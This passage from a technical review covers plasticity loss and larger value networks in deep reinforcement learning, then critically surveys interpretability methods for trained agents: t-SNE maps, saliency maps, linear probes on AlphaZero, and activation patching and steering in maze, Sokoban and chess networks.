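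Qiu and colleagues suggest that noisy activity in dormant units inflated the rank of the network without restarts, but they did not test this. They used a generous threshold for dormancy, counting a unit as dormant if its activity was at most half the layer's average. In the first layer of the policy network, about 45% of units were dormant but only about 17% had small gradients, so many units with low activity were still learning. The threshold also explains much of the poor result for restarts by activity alone. When Qiu and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.05, the return from these restarts rose from 39 to about 69, close to PRIME's. The study is a counterexample to a simple rule about rank, but it used only two random seeds and layers of 32 units, so it is not evidence for the opposite rule.

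Maheshwari and colleagues write that the cause of plasticity loss remains unknown. They cite earlier work by Lyle and others that found counterexamples to every proposed correlate, including inactive units, low rank and large weights.

A newer proposal is to measure the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) found that the loss had become almost flat in most directions before a network failed to learn a new task. They report that remedies aimed at quite different symptoms all prevented this flattening. The tiny singular value in the two-state example has the same effect, because changing the weights along its direction barely changes the predictions, so gradient descent makes little progress there. Curvature is therefore more directly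 related to learning than the number of active units is. Its effect also depends on the task, because a flat direction does no harm if the new targets never require a change along it.

### Shaping the features and reweighting the data

Two methods from 2026 start from mathematical models of learning with moving targets. Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, consider a linear output whose best weights w* drift over time. Let e = w − w* be the distance still to cover, Σ the matrix of average products between features, and b the average product of features and target. If Σ stays constant, then

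d‖e‖²/dt = −4 e·Σe − 2 e·Σ⁻¹(db/dt)

The first term reduces the error, and the second comes from the drift of the targets. Suppose two features have average squares of 1.9 and 0.1. Along the weak feature, the first term is a tenth as strong as it would be if both averages were 1, and the second is ten times as strong. An even spread, called isotropic, has no such weak direction.

Saheb Pasand and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes the patterns towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with the same width in every direction. In a recent variant of deep Q-learning, the penalty raised the area under the learning curve in 51 of 57 Atari games, with a median improvement of 138%. It also raised the rank and reduced the number of dormant units. Evening out the spread without imposing the bell shape helped less. They attribute the difference to rare extreme activations,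 which a Gaussian distribution makes less likely. The gains were smaller with PPO.

Rotating an isotropic Gaussian distribution leaves it unchanged, so the penalty, like the theorems about TD features, does not determine what individual units respond to.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, examine the stored experience instead. If an agent keeps all its experience, its 1,000th episode makes up only 0.1% of the data. Wu and colleagues prove that, if the network already fits the old data as well as it can, the contribution of new data to the initial gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k episodes. Changes in the targets also contribute to the gradient, and their contribution need not shrink in this way. DQN is partly protected because it discards its oldest experience once its memory is full, so the share of new data stops falling.

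Their method samples recent experiences more often, with an experience's weight falling linearly with age until it reaches a minimum. This improved several agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Nikishin and colleagues had found that a fresh network could learn well from a failing agent's old data. The two results are compatible, since old data may be useful to a new network and still outweigh new data in a network that already fits the old data.

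### Why larger value networks long failed to help

Larger value networks often did not perform better, whereas larger language and image models usually do. Sokar and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of DQN's layers in a version that made four times the usual number of updates. Scores improved slightly at best and remained far below those of a normal-width network with ReDo. The share of dormant units was about the same at every width, so much of the added capacity went unused.

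Larger networks could also make learning unstable. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave actor-critic agents larger modern networks and found that the agents performed poorly. They traced the instability to the gradients that the policy receives through the value network, and found that a shortage of data was not the main reason. Limiting the size of the weight matrices made the larger networks trainable.

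The squared error is another likely source of trouble, because a large jump in the target produces a large correction. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother et al., 2024) replaced it with a classification loss. The range of possible values is divided into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin. The predicted value is the average of the bins' values weighted by these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for a value of 3 and 0.4 for a value of 4 give 3.4. The target is a small bell curve around the usual TD target, spread over neighbouring bins. The correction to each bin's score is the difference between its predicted and target probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1 however far the target jumps.

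With this loss, larger networks performed better in Atari, robotic manipulation and chess without search, among other tasks. Farebrother and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to better handling of noisy and changing targets. The loss also means that the value is no longer φ(s)·w. The network still computes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's features for each bin, but it then converts those sums to probabilities, which is a nonlinear step.

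Normalisation inside the network also helped. Layer normalisation subtracts the average activation in a layer and divides by the standard deviation, so activations of (10, 20, 30) and (100, 200, 300) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Growing weights therefore cannot inflate the signal that reaches the next layer. *SimBa* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) combined layer normalisation with normalised inputs and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output so that signals can bypass the block. Agents with this architecture continued to improve as network size increased. Some plasticity loss remained, since Wu and colleagues found that reweighting the data still improved a SAC agent that used SimBa.

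*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali and colleagues, 2025) used the deepest networks so far, with up to 1,024 layers, layer normalisation and residual connections. Most earlier agents had between two and five layers. The agents learned to reach goals without receiving rewards. Their value network compares a representation of the current state and action with a representation of a goal, and learns to pick out which of several states came later in the same episode. This is also a classification task without bootstrapping. Depth improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. The paper also tested TD methods, which gained little from more than about four layers, so these results do not show that very deep networks work with bootstrapped targets.

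Greater depth also changed what the value network represented. In a maze, a network with four layers gave high values to positions close to the goal in a straight line, even if a wall stood between them and the goal. A network with 64 layers gave high values to positions along the path the agent had to take around the wall.

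## Reading trained networks: maps, saliency and probes

Researchers can draw a network's values for a maze on the floor plan and see whether they follow the walls. The hidden layers behind those values are harder to draw. DQN's last hidden layer, for example, produces 512 activations for every screen. Researchers have projected such activations onto two-dimensional maps, looked for the parts of the screen that most affect the output, and trained simple models to recover known concepts from the activations, all without editing the activations directly.

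### Maps of the last hidden layer

Mnih and colleagues recorded the activity of the last hidden layer of a trained DQN during two hours of Space Invaders. They used t-SNE to place each screen as a point on a flat map, and coloured the points by predicted value. Some screens that look different but have similar values lay close together. For example, near the end of a level, screens with and without the player's shields were neighbours. Mnih and colleagues attributed this to the shields mattering little by then.

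t-SNE works by turning distances into similarities. For two patterns a distance d apart in the full space, the similarity is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where the width σ adapts to how crowded the neighbourhood is. For two points a distance d apart on the map, it is proportional to 1/(1 + d²). The program moves the points around until the second set of similarities matches the first as closely as it can. Separating close neighbours costs it a lot, while placing distant patterns side by side costs it little.

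The two formulas differ to keep the points from crowding together in the middle of the map, but the difference distorts distances. With σ = 1, patterns at distances of 1 and 3 have similarities of 0.61 and 0.011. To reproduce these similarities, the distances on the map must be about 0.8 and 9.4 (ignoring the scaling that makes each set of similarities add up to 1), so a threefold difference in distance becomes about twelvefold. The adaptive width also makes loose and tight clusters look about the same size. The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them therefore mean little, and a different setting or starting arrangement can produce a different map.

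The smooth colouring of the Space Invaders map is weak evidence of abstraction, because DQN's output layer is linear and gives nearly the same value to screens with nearly the same activation pattern. Neighbouring screens that look different are more interesting, but they are hand-picked examples, and t-SNE sometimes puts distant patterns side by side. Measuring the distance between them in all 512 dimensions would show whether their patterns are actually close. Comparing the map with one made from raw pixels, or from an untrained network's activations, would show how much of the structure came from training.

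As a check, Mnih and colleagues included half an hour of human play, and the human and DQN states formed overlapping clusters. They took this as a sign that the representation generalises to play other than the agent's own, but it might also just mean that people and DQN see similar screens.

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a t-SNE map embeds the representation of a single agent, so it is unclear how to use the method to compare several.

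### Strategies read from clusters

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, used t-SNE maps to describe whole strategies. For each of three Atari games, they recorded the 512 activations of DQN's last hidden layer in 120,000 states, compressed them to 50 numbers per state, and ran t-SNE on the result. They then coloured each map by game quantities, such as the ball's position or the number of bricks left, and drew arrows between successive states.

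In Breakout, a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces above the bricks. Three clusters on the map contained states where DQN was digging on the left. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed until the tunnel was finished. It then moved to another group of clusters, which differed in whether the ball was above or below the bricks. One cluster came from an emulator bug that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. DQN gave these states high values, like those with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and his co-authors took this as evidence that DQN represented the dynamics of the game and not only the pixels.

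They concluded that DQN groups states hierarchically and that it learns an internal model of the game without being trained to do so. The bug supports the claim about an internal model fairly well, since a half-dug tunnel looks the same whether or not the ball has slipped through. However, the ball's position is also visible, and a ball above the bricks usually means points. The one-way path between the clusters is weaker evidence for a hierarchy. Bricks do not grow back, so any map that distinguishes a few missing bricks from a finished tunnel will have a one-way path.

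The Seaquest map was more useful for diagnosing the agent's weaknesses. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, and collects divers, earning a large reward for the divers only by surfacing with six of them. DQN scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts. States with a collected diver formed their own clusters, but their estimated values were no higher. The values varied instead with the oxygen level and the number of enemies, and the agent never collected more than two divers.

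DQN used its representation of divers. Surfacing completely without a diver loses a life, and the agent had learned not to do it. A feature can change which action has the highest value without changing the general level of the values, so colouring a map by value can hide the feature's effect.

Zahavy and colleagues also automated the method. Their program grouped states into 15 to 25 clusters, favouring groupings that kept successive states together, and treated each move between clusters as a skill. It calculated how often each move occurred and used this to work out a value for each cluster. These values closely matched DQN's, and none of 10,000 models built from random clusters scored better on the chosen criteria.

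Both checks are easier to pass than they seem. The program clustered states by their two t-SNE coordinates and DQN's value estimate, so states in the same cluster already had similar values. Random clusters ignore the order of play, so a grouping of the raw screens that respected that order would probably beat them too. The skills describe the agent's behaviour well, but they may not correspond to separate structures inside the network.

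### Which parts of the screen matter

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. Such maps are often hard to interpret, because a change that strongly affects the network may not resemble anything that could happen in the game.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred the screen instead. To test one location, they mixed the frame I with a blurred copy A:

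I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

The mask M is close to 1 at that location and fades to 0 around it. If the ball is there, the blur makes its position uncertain without adding a new object to the screen. They then measured the change in the policy's output scores (the numbers that the network converts into action probabilities):

S = ½ × the sum over actions of (score with I − score with I′)²

If two actions have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, and blurring changes them to 1.4 and 1.2, the saliency is ½ × (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.20. Repeating this every five pixels produces a map. A second map uses the change in the value V in the same way.

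Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to study agents that learned a policy and a value function with one shared network. Their Pong agent beat its built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle. The researchers inferred that the agent was carrying out a memorised sequence that exploited a predictable opponent, although it had seemed to lure the opponent down and then aim high. In Ms. Pac-Man, where their agents played badly, several of them responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts. The researchers then noticed that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero, not a penalty.

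The Pong account leaves out the agents' memory, which carried activations from one frame to the next. The blur affected only the current frame, so an agent could rely heavily on the ball's remembered path and still hardly react when the ball was blurred. An object with low saliency may therefore still have influenced the agent, even though its appearance in the current frame added little.

Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency method on agents trained to imitate an expert. For some agents, they printed the expert's most probable action as a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. Control agents saw random hints, so the researchers knew in advance which agents had useful hints. Both groups reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints.

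They also asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. The share choosing the control agent rose from 35.5% after ordinary videos to 58.1% after saliency maps were added. The maps evidently helped, though a quarter still chose the agent that relied on answers shown on the screen.

### Testing the stories

The hint pixels stay in one place and have one meaning, but in a real game, a bright patch on the wall in Breakout could mean that the agent is aiming at a tunnel, that it has learned something about that side of the screen, or that it only reacts to edges there. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers choose between such explanations and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of these proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence.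 One claim, by Zahavy and his co-authors, was that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and her co-authors objected that it is unclear what observation could show this to be false.

They then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of Atari games that let a researcher move the objects or change the score. Unlike blurring, these changes keep the screen consistent with the game's rules.

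| Explanation suggested by the map | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent looks for tunnels and aims at them | Move the wall, and the tunnel with it, sideways | The saliency of the tunnel fell when it moved left and rose when it moved right |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score as a guide to its route | Freeze the score, randomise it, reset it or make it count down | Rewards changed by differing amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same |
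| The Amidar agent watches for enemies that are close to it | Move enemies closer or farther away | Distance had almost no effect on the enemies' saliency |

The tunnel result is evidence against a general tunnel feature. If the agent had one, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel and stayed roughly as strong. But the agent had probably never seen most of these walls, so it may have had a feature that detects tunnels only in their usual place.

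In Amidar, the saliency map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score display, but not how the agent used it. Tampering with the display often led to an early death, yet the map looked nearly the same whether the tampering did a lot of harm or a little. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27.

Atrey and colleagues had the impression from watching the maps that nearby enemies were brighter. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between distance and brightness was weak and inconsistent across the five enemies. For one enemy it was −0.28, in the expected direction and unlikely to be due to chance, but it almost vanished when the researchers moved that enemy themselves. They recommended using saliency maps to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them.

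### Linear probes

A map or a saliency image leaves the researcher to supply the concept afterwards. With a probe, the researcher has to define the concept first. Suppose the concept is a number c for each state, such as the difference in the number of pieces on a chessboard, and z is the list of activations in some layer. A linear probe predicts

g(z) = w·z + b

and its weights w and offset b are chosen to minimise

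average of (g(z) − c)² + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

over many training examples. Only the probe learns, and the network stays as it was. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, which keeps the probe from fitting accidents in thousands of activations. The usual score, on states the probe has not seen, is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g(z))² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average of c. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. At 0.75, the squared errors are a quarter of those from guessing the average.

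The exclusive-or problem from the first section shows why the probe should be simple. A linear probe can't solve it from the two switches, but it can from a hidden layer that copies them and adds a unit for "both on". The layer adds no information, since the switches already determine the answer, but it puts the information in a form that a weighted sum can use. A probe with its own hidden units could solve the problem directly from the switches, so its success would not be evidence about the network.

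Researchers compare a probe on a hidden layer with one on the input to see whether the layer makes a concept easier to decode. A large layer of random units also does this for many concepts, so it is fairer to compare the trained layer with the same layer before training.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough study of this kind. AlphaZero suits the purpose because it learned chess only by playing itself, so any human concepts in its network did not come from human games. The researchers took concepts from the evaluation function of the chess program Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more, such as whether a piece is pinned or a player has both bishops. They trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at many points in AlphaZero's training, for each of the network's 20 blocks of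 layers, which output 16,384 activations each.

Plots of every probe's score by block and training step show when concepts became decodable from AlphaZero's network. Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was hardly decodable at first. The probe's score began to improve substantially after 16,000 training steps, and from 64,000 steps on, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten blocks. Scores for many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing fast. A second training run gave very similar results. Layer size alone cannot explain these gains, because the untrained and barely trained networks had layers of the same size.

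McGrath and colleagues used two explicit controls, the raw input and a random concept that assigned an arbitrary number to each position. The second is weaker than it sounds, because even a powerful probe should fail to predict arbitrary numbers for new positions. It would detect a mistake such as the same positions appearing in both training and test data, but not a probe that computes the concept by itself.

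Probe results also varied with depth in the network. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate improved from block to block, which suggests that the network computes some consequences of the opponent's next move before any search. Probes for threats in general and for some measures of material did best in an early block and much worse in later ones. The later blocks may have used this information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. In either case, a map of the last layer alone would not show it.

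McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation does not need to allow for such a capture, because its search always plays out an exchange before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for imminent captures. The pattern appeared in the first combination of concept, block and training step that they tried, so they had not gone looking for it.

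### Present but not necessarily used

AlphaZero's architecture makes it easy for information to survive without being used. From the second block on, each computes

z_next = ReLU(z + g(z))

where z is the block's input and g(z) is what its own layers add. Unless g(z) cancels part of z, that part passes straight through. A fact about the board could therefore travel through many blocks without any of them responding to it, and a probe would find it in every one.

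A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the concept. If kings in danger usually have fewer of their own pieces nearby, a probe for king safety could succeed by counting those pieces. Testing on new positions does not expose this problem if the same correlation holds there. Researchers also cannot always change one concept on the board without changing others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a pinned queen, which cannot move without exposing its own king to check.

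They also predicted AlphaZero's value from the human concepts. Early in training, material contributed most to the prediction, and king safety and mobility became important only later, which is a natural order for a chess player to learn in. The concept scores came from the board rather than the network's activations, so the result shows what AlphaZero's judgments correlate with but not how it reaches them.

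A poor score is just as hard to interpret. AlphaZero could have 64 units, one per square, each active when the opponent's queen stands on that square and AlphaZero can capture it. Together, those units would show whether the queen can be captured, but a probe that has to keep most of its weights at zero might use only the squares where queens are captured most often and miss captures elsewhere. This may be why concepts involving pawns had some of the lowest scores in the study, since there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece.

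Researchers studying language networks had run into the same difficulty. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how work between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a wide range of information present in these networks' activations, and they warn that drawing conclusions from its presence still requires careful thought.

### Concepts without a name

Probes of this kind can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players might not have. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse ones, and looked for a vector v that satisfies

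v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for matching positions in the better and the worse line. Among the vectors that satisfy all these conditions, they preferred those with small, mostly zero entries. The version published in 2025, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, describes this as a convex optimisation problem, a kind that a computer can solve reliably.

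Most directions found this way may mean nothing to a person. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only those that another network could learn from examples and that did not already seem to be present in human games. They then tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn these concepts. Each grandmaster solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles.

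The players' improvement is a different sort of evidence from a probe's score, because they learned something from one set of positions that they could apply to another, without anyone having to name the concept. What they learned is less certain. AlphaZero often gives up material for long-term advantages, so a grandmaster might improve just by learning to expect that kind of move. Teaching a second group with equally surprising positions chosen without the concept vectors would show how much the concepts contributed. Four players is also a very small sample, and their improvement does not show whether AlphaZero itself relies on the concept vectors.

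### Other games and robots

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) applied similar probes to AlphaZero in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. It also tested whether the agent's play reflected the probed concepts, which a probe alone cannot show.

Chess networks differ in where they represent human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer (the type of network used in language models) with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could decode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from deeper ones, whose representations they describe as "alien". This drop is large if half of the test positions contained each concept, because 50% would then be no better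 than guessing. But probes for threats and material in AlphaZero also became less accurate with depth, and McGrath and colleagues suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the network no longer used the information or had re-encoded it.

Probes have also acquired a practical use in robotics. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe to read how much of a task remained from the activations of π0.5, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. In a successful run of length T, the target at time t was 1 − t/T, which falls from 1 to 0. When the robot is working, their monitor computes

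probe's estimate − (1 − t/μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful run. A high number means that the robot is behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm above a set threshold.

The probe needed only successful runs for training, and the simulated tests used 300 of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues report scores of 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every failure gets a higher number than every success. The monitor was 5 to 20,000 times as fast as monitors that rely on a separate large model.

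Some of this success could come from the step count rather than the probe. Suppose successful runs take 100 steps on average and the robot is still running at step 150. The expected amount remaining is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the monitor outputs 0.5 even if the probe indicates that the task is finished. Failed runs tend to last longer, so a monitor that only counted steps would detect some of them and would make a good baseline.

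The study is also about a model fine-tuned on recorded demonstrations, not on rewards. Its target is still closely related to a value function. If a robot received −1 for every step until it finished, and γ were 1, the value of a state would be minus the expected number of steps remaining. A network can apparently learn to represent something like this without being trained on values.

### A comparison with the brain

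Probes can also predict things other than human concepts, such as brain activity. Neuroscientists used fMRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity, to scan people playing Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders. They then used the hidden-layer activations of DQNs processing the same games to predict responses in different parts of the brain. The hidden layers best matched activity along the dorsal visual pathway, which helps to guide movement, and in the posterior parietal cortex, where that pathway leads.

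The location is plausible because a player has to turn the position of a ball or car into a hand movement. The match suggests that the brain and DQN make some of the same properties of the screen easy to read, but it does not show that they compute those properties in the same way or use them for the same purpose. A moving ball affects both the player's visual system and DQN's filters, so any signals that follow the ball will correlate with each other. The comparison also starts from whole layers, so a good match does not identify which features produced it.

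## Changing activations to test what they do

A probe can decode information that the network doesn't use, so researchers change the activations to test whether the network uses it. If a direction in the can-collecting robot's hidden layer stands for "low battery", pushing the activations along it should send a fully charged robot to its charger, while pushing them equally far in a random direction should not.

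### Replacing, adding and removing

In patching, a researcher runs a network on two inputs and copies some activations from one run into the other. For example, they could run the robot's network on a scene with a full battery, but replace a few activations with those from the same scene with an empty battery. If the robot now heads for the charger, the difference in those activations affects its choice.

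Steering adds a vector v to the activations:

φ′ = φ + αv

where α sets the strength. The vector often comes from a probe's weights, or from subtracting the activations for one input from those for another. Ablation removes part of the network's activity, usually by setting it to zero, to see what the network can no longer do.

In the last hidden layer of a network with V(s) = φ(s)·w, steering by adding αv to φ(s) changes the value by αv·w. This makes a random vector a weaker control than it seems, because in a large layer nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to w. With 512 units, the typical cosine between a random vector and w is about 1/√512, or 0.04, so the random vector has about 4% of the effect of an equally long one that points along w. A mislabelled direction can easily have a larger effect than that if it affects the output at all. A better test is whether the behaviour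 changes in the specific way the label predicts, such as the robot going to the charger rather than just dropping its can.

### Moving the cheese in a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million weights that looks for cheese in a maze. Other researchers had trained it with PPO, always placing the cheese near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to that corner anyway.

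About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each of which is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, this should change the agent's behavior only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. They checked 200 mazes at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent's most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

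As a control, they patched 11 other channels chosen at random. The table shows the average change in the agent's action probabilities across every open square in 30 mazes.

| Patched channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese channels, as expected from their label. But about 70% of their effect remained even when the cheese had not moved. Either these channels also carry other information about the maze, or simply mixing activations from two mazes disturbs the network. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is somewhat weaker than their hypothesis would suggest.

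In one experiment, they set a single activation, out of 32,768, to 5.5. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect, they took the nth root of the probability of walking straight to the target along a path of n steps, which gives an average probability per step. On 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is only 2.6%. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

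They also made a "cheese vector" by taking the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a "top-right vector" made the agent more likely to go to that corner, but subtracting it had no effect. If either feature had worked like a dial, both adding and subtracting its vector would have affected the agent's behavior.

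An intervention can also correct a label, as the cheese vector shows. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector stood for wanting cheese, subtracting it should work wherever the cheese is, so "cheese at this location" is a better label. Mini and colleagues describe such edits as using the network's "internal motivational API", but they also suggest that subtracting the vector mostly prevents the network from detecting the cheese there.

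### Writing a plan into a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban. Unlike the cheese in the maze, planned moves are not visible in the network's input. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent, of a type called DRC, is recurrent, so its activations carry over from one step to the next. It has three layers, each with 32 activations per square in its memory, and runs all three layers three times before every move. Its designers did not give it a model of the game.

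Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. A second probe predicted the agent's own steps. Both probes did far better when given the agent's activations than when given the board itself. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it extra computation.

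To test whether the agent follows these routes, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. A probe has a separate weight vector for each possible answer, so they added the vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long one. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar length instead. They made 200 levels of each type from 25 designs in eight orientations.

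| Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, from probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, from probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their success varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 3, the five sets of random vectors had an average success rate of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one set must have succeeded in about 70% of the levels or more. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it, leaving only the long route. The test of the box's route in layer 3 is more convincing, since random vectors rarely worked there.

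Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The edits are good evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, and consists mainly of examples in which the probes first showed an unworkable route and later a better one.

### Reading the plan from single channels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had already found that a DRC agent's activations predict its moves about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

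In a follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that researchers can read the plan without a probe, because many individual channels stand for a direction of movement. If the channel for "right" is active at a square, a box on that square will later move right. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, which together store the plan. They could not find a clear meaning for 21 of the others.

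To test this classification, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps, then let the network recompute their activations from a single observation. The solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

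Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a different move than the one it had chosen. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe vectors. The gap was much smaller for box movements (86.3% against 82.5%). They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but do not control it. The direction that best predicts a move is therefore not always the best one for changing it.

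The network builds a plan through the weights between path channels, which extend each route a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and cancel it. If there are two possible routes for the same box, the channels for different directions inhibit each other until only the stronger one remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, zeroing the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. Four other independently trained networks had similar channels and weights.

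Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activity in path channels to action values, because the activity spreads back from targets much as value spreads back from rewards. However, each step in training carries a penalty of 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value, and the activations do not reflect route length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet first. Someone who watched only the agent's choices might wrongly conclude that it compares the lengths of routes.

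### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a network with search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters and 15 layers. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can patch one square at a time.

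They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move, and kept the 22,500 that Leela could solve and a smaller version of the network could not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move. (Moves by both sides count here, so the rook move is the third.)

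For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece. They selected changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the smaller network's, to avoid differences detectable by a simple rule of thumb. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing one square's activations with those from the altered board. They measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela assigns to that move.

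Patching the landing square of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. Those 61 squares exclude the altered square and the landing square of the first move.

Jenner and colleagues also found a path the information takes from h4 to g6. A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. In one head in layer 12, they zeroed the single weight that passes information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

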